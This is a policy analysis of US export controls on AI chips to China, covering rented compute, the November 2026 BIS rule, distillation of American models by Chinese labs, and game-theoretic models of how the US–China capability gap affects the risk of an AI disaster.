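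IFP estimated in October that China rented about 1 million of its 4.6 million H100-equivalents, a little under a quarter. It expected the rented share to reach almost a third by the end of 2027, or 2.8 million of 8.8 million. ChinaTalk's estimate for November is about a fifth, whereas in April the newsletter had estimated more than a third. The change came with a new model of China's total, so the percentage is sensitive to how many other chips an analyst believes China has.

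Rented chips matter more for training than their share suggests, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. When ChinaTalk counts only compute that could train the most advanced models, the rented share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. An analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, suggests that four Chinese labs trained six of their leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

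Epoch AI tracks overseas sites with likely Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the compute at them. Regulators could therefore check most of this known compute with a few inspections, although Epoch may miss smaller sites and tenants who rent through middlemen.

### The rule of November 16, 2026

BIS restricted renting on November 16, 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s,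 or five of Nvidia's large Blackwell racks, exceed the threshold. Huawei's site at Horinger has over a hundred times that capacity.

A Chinese company cannot stay under the limit by dividing its work among connected data centres, because BIS adds their capacity together. The rule also covers anyone who uses the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Sellers must find out who owns their customers' customers. If a data centre's operator will not answer, BIS presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

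Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing future access to American chips. To reduce smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips shipped to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the shipments monthly. The Vanguard USA (2026) adds that Washington may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

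The largest gap in the rules is an exemption for recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. A company can rent any number of chips if it uses them only for recommendations and files a notice with BIS. DayOne, which operates the two biggest Johor sites, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Chips that rank videos can also train language models, so BIS has to decide how to check what tenants do with them. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, warned that a broad reading of the exemption would create a very large loophole.

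The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, since a chip installed there has not left the country. A Chinese company could in principle lose access to servers in Johor and rent others in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this point.

Enforcement is also uncertain. BIS will consider each licence application separately and has named no deciding factors, so it could approve most of them. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Critics accuse Lutnick, whose department must enforce it, of stalling earlier action against chip diversion. A week after the rule came out, according to ChinaTalk, Trump persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had resigned during a scandal over diverted chips and espionage.

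There may also be a legal challenge. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. But WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS's current interpretation would make years of openly conducted business illegal after the fact, and data-centre operators could cite the agency's earlier advice in their defence.

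ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule could delay China's supply of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips from reaching a given level. In the model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The share it stops depends on what the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much leaks through middlemen. This share is the biggest unknown in the model and accounts for about half the spread in its results.

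Suppose the rule covers 95 percent of rented compute, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and a quarter of the remainder leaks. The rule then stops 57 percent of rented compute (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75) and delays China's compute by about six months. If a generous reading of the recommender exemption halves the coverage, the delay falls to about three months.

These figures are months of compute, and they overstate the gain in model quality. IFP's totals imply that China's compute would have doubled about every 15 months without the rule. Losing a third of it would undo a little over half a doubling, or about nine months of growth. But on IFP's October figures, doubling the ratio of American to Chinese compute adds only 3.25 months to the American lead in models, so the same loss would lengthen that lead by about two months.

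The first reported effects came within two weeks. Ahmed cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of spare data-centre capacity in Asia. Both fit what the rule's supporters expected, but existing tenants still had most of their 90 days left, and Oracle had cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent before the rule appeared.

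### Chips that China designs or makes itself

A Chinese company can also design an AI chip and have TSMC or Samsung make it. The factory may have trouble telling such a chip from an ordinary processor, especially if the customer is vague about its purpose. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* added checks for factories and for the firms that package finished chips. These companies had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless they certified certain facts about it themselves.

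The November 2026 rule removes much of this self-certification for Chinese designers, who now generally need approval from BIS. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much AI compute this route supplied. The factories' new checks may reveal the amount, but they may also delay many harmless phone chips, because BIS processes licences slowly.

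Huawei has also relied on foreign factories. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* included chips Huawei had made from TSMC's silicon in China's supply, but expected tighter sanctions to leave only what could be smuggled. The alternative is SMIC, whose manufacturing process gives worse performance and lower yields, meaning more of the chips on each piece of silicon fail.

SMIC's main difficulty is lithography. The Dutch and American governments have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and BIS restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2022, 2023 and 2024. China can use older machines to make decent AI chips, but not the best chips.

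Memory is now an even tighter limit. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. Only about 16 percent of the AI chips that Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The others used stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes. If those supplies ran out before Chinese memory production grew, Huawei could finish only about a sixth as many chips.

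Huawei announced that its Ascend 960DT, a training chip, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. The new design could make better use of each unit of memory, but Huawei will still have to obtain that memory, so the chip may not change China's total compute very much. However, domestic production is the only source of chips that Washington cannot cut off by refusing a licence, and it will matter more the longer the competition lasts.

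### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A language model first learns to imitate text from the internet. To reach the frontier, developers then rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts hard problems many times and learns which approaches work by being rewarded for each success. Most attempts fail, which makes the method expensive. American companies use more than half their compute for such methods, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

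Distillation lets a follower skip many failed attempts by learning from a stronger model's solutions. If the follower's own model solves a certain type of problem once in 50 attempts, it needs about 50 attempts to produce one solution to learn from. A stronger model that succeeds half the time supplies one after about two. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how a stronger model can also write practice problems, remove errors from training data, and grade the weaker model's work. Grading is especially valuable for long tasks because, while almost any model can check a sum, only a capable one can judge whether a large program still works after being translated into another programming language.

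In one published experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. DeepSeek owned both models, and many companies make cheaper versions of their own products in the same way. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), an essay from Fudan University, objects that American labs now call this widely accepted technique theft when Chinese companies use it. Anthropic and OpenAI's complaint is that Chinese labs obtained their models' answers through unauthorised access. China has rejected the accusations.

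In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude in one set of campaigns. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these messages contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that the worked examples behind DeepSeek's R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens.

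In September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages to five Chinese companies over five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them, mostly on software engineering and long tasks. The total was 11 times the February figure, but better detection may explain part of the increase.

These figures measure how much Chinese labs collected and are only indirect evidence of how much it helped. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap could almost double, which is close to IFP's estimate of 6.5 months.

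CNAS explains that nobody can directly measure how much distillation helps Chinese models, because a researcher would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that the labs keep secret. Chinese models come closest to American ones on science and coding tests, where distillation should help most, but that may be because Chinese companies have put more effort into skills that customers pay for.

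CNAS still concludes that the technique must help, because companies in a fiercely competitive market would otherwise be making a strange mistake. That is reasonable evidence of some benefit, but it does little to establish whether the benefit is two months or eight.

ByteDance could provide a partial test of IFP's estimate. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* recounts that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly feared Washington's reaction and believed that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake. If ByteDance keeps pace with Chinese labs that do distil, without having many more chips than they do, IFP's estimate is probably too high.

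### Can the labs stop it?

American labs now hide most of the reasoning behind their models' answers and look for signs that a customer is collecting training data. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data collected by 90 to 99 percent. It also charges for suspicious requests that its models refuse. The new defences might reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 percent.

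Reducing the data by that much may not reduce the benefit by the same proportion. A 90 percent reduction from 180 million messages leaves 18 million, more than Anthropic reported for all three companies in February. A 99 percent reduction leaves 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, though that experiment involved a much smaller model. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences.

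Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. In mathematics, the reasoning may be almost all there is to copy. But in programming, customers have to see the code and the steps the model takes, and ChinaTalk points out that a rival can check copied code by running it. Chinese models seem to have gained most from American ones in coding, which is also the skill AI needs to speed up AI research.

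The government has done less about distillation than about chips. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to help companies defend themselves. That month a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible.

### Other advantages of coming second

Even without distillation, a follower would know which ideas had worked. A frontier lab may have to run ten experiments to find one good method, while a follower that hears about the result can go straight to that method. Epoch AI notes that such knowledge also spreads through gossip and researchers who change jobs.

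Followers also save money on data. ChinaTalk gives the example of a lab that waits a few months and then pays a tenth of the original price for collections of expert answers and simulated workplaces in which models can practise. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply data used to train Chinese models. A ban on such sales might be easier to enforce than a ban on distillation, because the sellers are known companies subject to American law.

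Once one Chinese lab has learned something from Claude and released its own model with open weights, other Chinese labs can learn it from that model without using Claude. American companies also benefit from such releases, and the House committee found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy. The committee considers this a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.

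A rival would gain capability most suddenly by stealing an American lab's weights. Stolen weights are the whole model, whereas distillation passes on only some of its skills. The thief would still need many chips to run the model for millions of users, but far fewer to use it for a cyberattack. ChinaTalk warns that stricter chip controls may give Chinese labs more reason to steal weights. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, ending its licence requirement for exporting weights. That requirement applied to lawful exporters and would have done little to deter theft.

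### Which channels cost the most time

A source that supplies a fifth of China's compute shortens the United States' lead by about one month, assuming the same 3.25 months of lead for each doubling of the compute ratio. The table uses this rate to roughly compare the channels.

| Channel | What it is assumed to supply | Cost to the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed chips, if all 900,000 arrived | A fifth of China's compute | 1 month |
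| Smuggled chips | A fifth of China's compute | 1 month |
| Rented chips | A fifth to a third of China's compute | 1 to 2 months |
| All chips of American design | 65 percent of China's compute, as forecast for 2027 | 5 months |
| Distillation | As much benefit as four times the chips | 6.5 months |

Distillation is worth more than all the American chips combined. This ranking is not certain, because IFP's August figures imply up to 4.5 months per doubling, and at that rate the chips are worth 6.8 months and distillation about 7. But no single chip channel is worth nearly as much as distillation under either assumption.

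The comparison covers only the quality of the best model. If China lost a third of its chips, it could also run a third fewer copies of the model, and distillation cannot make up for that loss. The table therefore understates the value of closing the chip channels.

Chip supply and distillation also affect each other. A lab needs chips to train on the answers it has collected, so a severe shortage would make distillation less useful. Until a shortage is that severe, distillation lets the follower use its own chips for other work, because Claude generates the answers on American chips.

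Washington can reverse some of these transfers much faster than others. Rentals are the easiest to reverse, because a data centre can end a tenant's access within the 90-day term. A sold or smuggled chip stays in China until it wears out, but it matters less as other chips arrive. For example, licensed sales of 900,000 H200s would equal a fifth of China's compute in October 2026, but a tenth of the total that IFP forecast for the end of 2027. Nvidia's B300 already has more than three times the H200's TPP.

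Copied capability is harder to undo. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or make a lab forget a method. But a follower has to keep copying to stay close, because each new American model has skills the last one lacked. If distillation stopped completely, Chinese labs would keep what they had learned and fall behind only as the frontier moved on. Their lag would grow by at most one month each month, and only that fast if they made no progress themselves. If they advanced at half the leader's pace, they would take 13 months to fall another 6.5 months behind.

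A copied model also stays dangerous after it is no longer competitive. A model that can break into computers will still be able to do so a year later, wherever defenders have not fixed the weaknesses it can find.

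## What race models say about the size of the gap

Anthropic argues that developers on both sides become less careful as the capability gap narrows. Economists and political scientists have tested that idea with mathematical models of races. A model specifies the players, their choices and how much each player values every outcome. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so the percentages below are illustrations and not forecasts. The models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions make a small gap dangerous and which make it safer.

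### A lead that pays for precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work extends. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

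A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The latter is close to Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that nothing would matter after a Chinese victory.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. To overtake, the follower has to set its safety level at least D below the leader's. Call the follower's safety level s when it just draws level, which means that the leader's is s + D. Winning from there is worth s to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)(s + D), because the leader succeeds with probability s + D and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower is indifferent between the two when

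s = (1 − e)(s + D).

Solving for s gives (1 − e)D/e, so the leader's safety level, s + D, is D/e. The leader chooses this level, up to the maximum of 1. If it took more precautions, the follower would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. If it took fewer, it would still win, but with a greater chance of disaster. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − D/e, or zero if D is at least e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for teams that know each other's capabilities.

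If enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. Halving the gap to 0.15 halves the leader's safety level and raises the risk to 70 percent. The follower's safety level also falls, from 0.3 to 0.15, but this doesn't affect the risk in the model because the follower loses.

The gap in this formula is the lead divided by the time a developer could save by dropping all its precautions. If that would save 20 months, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.3 and a three-month lead is a gap of 0.15. If it would save only six months, a six-month lead is a gap of 1, and the leader can be completely safe however hostile the two sides are. A lead in months is therefore of little use for judging safety without an estimate of how many months a reckless follower could save. Gan's assumption that developers spend 5 percent of their compute on safety research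 suggests a small saving, but long tests and staged releases could make it much larger.

Halving enmity reduces the risk as much as doubling the gap, since the risk depends only on the ratio of the two. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies this to a pledge by AI companies to donate part of any enormous profits. If the winner gave away half and all the companies valued the donations as much as their own profits, enmity would in effect fall by half. With a gap of 0.15, the risk would drop from 70 percent to 40 percent.

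The gap is so important here because of two assumptions: the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, and only the winner can cause a disaster.

### When luck can decide the race

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxed both assumptions. The final version appeared in 2024 as *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In this model, the two players also choose safety levels, but a higher score improves a player's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The size of the improvement depends on a number m, called decisiveness. If m is 8, for example, a player whose score is 0.1 higher wins 69 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

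Solving their equations for an enmity of 0.5 shows how much luck changes the effect of the gap.

| Capability gap | Disaster risk if the higher score always wins | Disaster risk if luck plays a part (m = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 70% | 46% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

A smaller gap is still more dangerous, but not by as much. When the gap falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the leader cuts its safety level from 0.71 to 0.58 and the follower cuts its own from 0.53 to 0.49. Two tied players each choose a safety level of 2/(me), or 1 if that is lower. Neither takes any precautions if the slightest advantage in score decides the race, but if luck plays a part, dropping a precaution improves a player's odds of winning only a little and may not be worth the danger.

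Luck also makes a wide gap less safe. If the leader always won, it could take every precaution at a gap of 0.5. With the same gap and an m of 8, the follower wins about a fifth of the time, and it is less careful than the leader.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous overall. Emery and colleagues expect a race to be decisive if everyone knows how to build powerful AI, for instance because larger versions of today's systems would be enough, and less decisive if developers still had to find new methods and could not predict who would find them. A compute lead is most useful in a decisive race, but losing part of the lead would also increase the danger most in that kind of race.

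Knowing the rival's capability can also raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each is equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both.

Emery and colleagues found that this last increase depends on how decisive the race is. Players compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut their precautions when they learn that they are close. In one set of simulations, knowing the rival's capability raised the average risk only when m was above about 6. Better measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models could therefore ease or intensify the race, depending partly on how large the gap turned out to be.

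The danger grows if the loser can also cause a disaster. Losers tend to be the less capable players, which cut more corners. Each player also has less reason to take precautions when its safety depends partly on how careful the other is. A model that includes this risk seems more realistic than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could do harm whether or not China was ahead.

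### A follower with a chance worth taking

In both of these models, a close race is the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows how a close race can instead be safer than an unequal one. In its model, two states choose when to use a new technology and how much risk to take with it.

Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in every round it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait or use any version of the technology up to its own level. A more powerful version is more likely to win the race, but a state does not yet understand the most powerful version it can build well, so using that version is more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 the danger disappears. Winning is worth 0, losing −e, and a disaster −1 to both states.

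A simplified, single-round calculation shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose the leader has reached level 2 and the follower is at level 1. If the follower uses its technology now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 70 percent chance of changing nothing. The attempt therefore has a 30 percent chance of ending the race.

If the follower is sure it will lose by waiting, the attempt gives it a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss e, but also a 10 percent chance of a disaster. It should gamble if 0.3e is greater than 0.1. It therefore gambles when its enmity e is 0.8, since 0.3e is then 0.24, and waits when e is 0.3, since 0.3e is then only 0.09.

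Now suppose that the follower catches up and both states are at level 2. Either can use the weaker version with a better understanding of it, so that the 30 percent consists of a 29 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster. Each state would have an even chance of winning if both waited, so it has only half as much to gain from acting early. It should use the technology if 0.15e is greater than 0.01, which is true for an enmity of 0.8 and for one of 0.3. (This assumes that the level-2 version would not improve the odds of winning enough to justify its greater danger.)

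Catching up therefore has opposite effects on risk at the two levels of enmity. With an enmity of 0.8, the follower's attempts become safer, going from one disaster for every two wins to one for every 29. With an enmity of 0.3, a follower that had been waiting starts to take a risk. In the full model, too, a gap is more dangerous than a tie if enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. If either is lower, a tie is more dangerous, unless both states are content to wait until the technology is safe.

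The leader's behaviour also depends on the follower's. A leader that expects the follower to make a reckless attempt may use its own technology sooner, to finish the race before the follower causes a disaster. A larger lead does not always make the leader more patient, although Amodei hopes it would.

A follower so far behind that even a gamble would probably fail has no reason to try, and the overall risk is often lowest in that case. As the follower catches up, it becomes capable enough to gamble before it is close enough to be careful. If enmity between the United States and China is high, the current gap of about six months could be more dangerous than either a much larger or a much smaller one. However, Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model to fine-tune the gap and suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, less enmity never increases the risk.

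They also found that making a technology safer can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Just above that level the follower holds back, and the total risk drops. Lowering the chance from 18 to 16 percent would lead the follower to use its most powerful version again, which would raise the total risk. Partial help with a follower's safety research could therefore increase the risk.

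These results hold only if the follower can win with weaker technology. If the leader could always block such an attempt, the follower would have no reason to gamble. The assumption that level 3 is perfectly safe matters less, since Stafford and colleagues got similar results without it.

### Four worlds in which to pause or race

Governments may have to choose between racing and pausing rather than decide how many precautions to take. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, and does so safely.

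The outcome depends on the gap and on C, the cost of a catastrophe compared with the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues distinguish four worlds:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, the states face a trust dilemma, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races.

Their formulas show which world applies at a given gap. The table assumes that the winner takes everything and that luck matters little. Racing is worth 0.15 on the scale used for the gap, so a state that raced while its rival paused could make up a gap of 0.1 but not 0.3.

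| Cost of a catastrophe | No gap | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the value of winning | Preemption | Preemption | Subversion |
| Twice the value of winning | Trust | Preemption | Subversion |
| Five times the value of winning | Trust | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A leader with a gap of 0.3 has a 95 percent chance of winning if both states pause. Racing would raise that to only 99 percent, which is not worth a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The follower can raise its chance from 5 to 18 percent by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless it considers a catastrophe about four times as bad as winning is good.

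Subversion is still much safer than Preemption because the follower usually loses. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent of 18 percent, or just under 3 percent, compared with 15 percent if both states race. Narrowing the gap from 0.3 to 0.1, as in the first two rows of the table, therefore makes a catastrophe more than five times as likely.

With the inputs used here, if the gap closes completely, two states that trust each other can agree to pause when a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues describe mutual racing as dominant near parity, but here that is true only below this threshold. A smaller gap makes the follower more willing to join a pause, because it has a fair chance of winning without racing, and the leader less willing, because its victory is no longer nearly certain.

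*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more pessimistic account of mutual racing. A disaster harms everyone, whoever causes it, so the harm appears in all of a player's options and cancels out when the player compares them. The fear of being second then decides the choice. But the harm cancels out only if a player's own restraint does little to make a disaster less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a winner that pauses causes no catastrophe, so the prospect of a large enough harm can stop the race.

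The model leaves out many things a government could do. Each state chooses once, cannot react to the other's choice, and has no option between a full pause and a race with a 15 percent risk.

### When a leader waits for its rival

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any moment in response to the other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, below 1. If the more advanced company's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle, a disaster becomes possible, and it becomes more likely as the excess grows.

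In this model, neither company wins the race permanently, and both earn profits until a disaster ends those profits for both. A company's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a rate β. A company that races therefore gains at its rival's expense, but also puts its own future profits at risk.

Fudenberg and Koh compare constant racing with a pacing strategy, in which a follower always races until it catches up. The leader may race to a certain distance above the safety level and then pause until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Once both companies are level with each other and with safety knowledge, they advance at speed g.

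Whether companies can sustain pacing depends on how dangerous racing is. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g to a company's speed. If both companies race, the profits of each grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the average disaster rate from racing is lower than this, the companies cannot sustain pacing. A company that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If the disaster rate is higher than that, slowing down is the better choice even against a rival that always races, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two values, both racing and pacing are possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1.

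When the disaster rate is 0.9, both outcomes are possible. In that case, for a leader exactly at the safety level with a lead of 0.1, racing forever is worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. Slowing down is worth 0.370 times that profit rate if the follower will also slow down after catching up, but only 0.340 times if the follower will keep racing. The leader should therefore slow down only if it trusts the follower to do the same after catching up.

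A larger lead makes waiting less attractive. With a lead of 0.4, slowing down at once has a calculated value of 0.339, even if the follower would later cooperate. The leader does better by continuing to race, because if it slowed down, its advantage would shrink for four times as long before both companies could benefit from pacing.

This is a problem for the argument that a long lead gives a country time to be careful. Amodei treats a lead as time that can be used up on caution, but a country also has a reason to keep a lead that earns it money or power every day. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader willingly gives up a large lead only if the danger is high enough. The companies in the model count only their own losses from a disaster, so a government that cared about lives as well as profits would slow down sooner.

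Secrecy makes pacing harder. If companies use new models internally before releasing them, a company that cheats can race ahead for some time before its rival notices. If the rival responds after a delay of L, the cheating company gains a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed at which safety knowledge advances, as a fraction of the maximum speed. If g is one half, six months of secrecy give a lead of three months of full-speed progress. For disaster rates in the middle range, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models before their release.

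Two assumptions particularly favour pacing: that safety knowledge keeps advancing however little the companies invest in it, and that no company can win a victory that ends the competition. If a lead could become permanent domination, as Bessent fears, the leader would have much more reason to keep racing.

### More compute for one side or for both

Unlike the models above, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) treats compute as a separate input, which makes it the most direct test of what chip sales and export controls might do. Players buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. In the main version, any player can cause a disaster.

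Its main parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as systems grow more powerful. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute used for them, and one player's odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1. If θ is 0.5 and the player doubles the compute for both, the odds improve to about 4.8 to 1. If θ is 2, they worsen to 2.8 to 1, because the added power raises the risk more than the extra safety work lowers it. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel and the odds stay the same.

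Cheap compute for everyone therefore makes the race safer if safety keeps up with performance and more dangerous if it does not. If only one player gets cheap compute, a large enough discount makes a disaster extremely unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured player can win while being careful. A modest discount can reduce safety, because the rivals can still compete. The model's prices are in arbitrary units, so it can't show whether a compute lead of 16 to 1 is large enough.

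Jensen and colleagues tested which side a government should help by giving one player twice the other's productivity in performance research, then halving the price of compute for one of them. If θ is low, helping the less productive player is better, because the gap narrows and that player no longer has to cut corners on safety to keep up. If θ is high, helping the more productive player is better, because a narrower gap leads both to neglect safety. Jensen and colleagues think a high θ is more likely.

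But when θ is high, the safest policy in this comparison is not to make compute cheaper for either player. The result supports Anthropic's opposition to chip sales more than it supports a rapid expansion of American data centres. It also depends on the assumption that the only reward for better performance is a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. A player that also wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake might use a large advantage to go faster.

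Helping the more careful side can also make a race more dangerous. If one player thinks safety is only slightly harder to achieve than its rival thinks it is, giving that player cheaper compute often increases the risk, because the rival responds by cutting more corners. Helping the careful player is reliably safer only if the rival is far more complacent and only the winner can cause a disaster. So even if American developers take more precautions than Chinese ones, a slightly larger American lead would not necessarily reduce the risk.

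In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask what happens when every company has more resources. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each divides a limited budget between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

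Dividing the same total budget among more companies leads them to spend a larger share on speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. A company that drops out would still suffer if another caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of companies. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that extra resources can leave a small number of companies room to invest in safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, extra resources increase the danger instead. Cutting everyone's compute could therefore make a race between a few companies slower but less safe.

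This result counts against the view that less compute always means less danger, though it does not apply directly to export controls, which take compute from one side only. The result also suggests that the number of competing American and Chinese labs may matter as much as the gap between the two countries. A company that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too, because they no longer need to go as fast to keep their chance of winning.

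### Why the models give different answers

The models disagree mainly about what a follower can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows the follower's capability stays just far enough ahead that the follower has no gamble worth making. A narrower gap then only leaves the leader less room for precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower can win from behind, so catching up can remove its reason to gamble. Laboratory races can partly test whether real followers behave this way.

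The models also differ over what a lead is worth to the leader. If the race ends with a single prize, a large lead makes victory nearly certain, so the leader gains almost nothing by going faster. If the lead brings continuing profits, the leader has a reason to keep racing to protect it. The American lead over China probably has both kinds of value. Anthropic emphasises the decisive advantage that the leader might gain, but American companies also earn money every month that they stay ahead.

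The conditions in the table are therefore as important as the effects.

| Model | Effect of a smaller gap on the leader | Effect on the follower | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Takes fewer precautions | Takes fewer precautions, but still loses | Rises |
| Emery and colleagues | Takes fewer precautions | Usually takes fewer precautions | Rises, but less steeply if luck matters |
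| Stafford and colleagues, high enmity and a capable follower | Has less need to act before a reckless follower does | Stops gambling once it is level | Falls |
| Stafford and colleagues, moderate enmity or a weak follower | May use the technology earlier | Starts to take risks | Rises |
| Roussel and colleagues | Becomes less willing to pause | Becomes more willing to join a pause | Usually rises, though tied states may agree to pause |
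| Fudenberg and Koh, moderate danger | Becomes more willing to wait | Races until it is level | Falls if both then pace |
| Jensen and colleagues, safety much harder for powerful systems | Spends less on safety | Keeps cutting corners | Rises |
| Jensen and colleagues, safety little harder for powerful systems | Still invests in safety | Cuts fewer corners | Falls |
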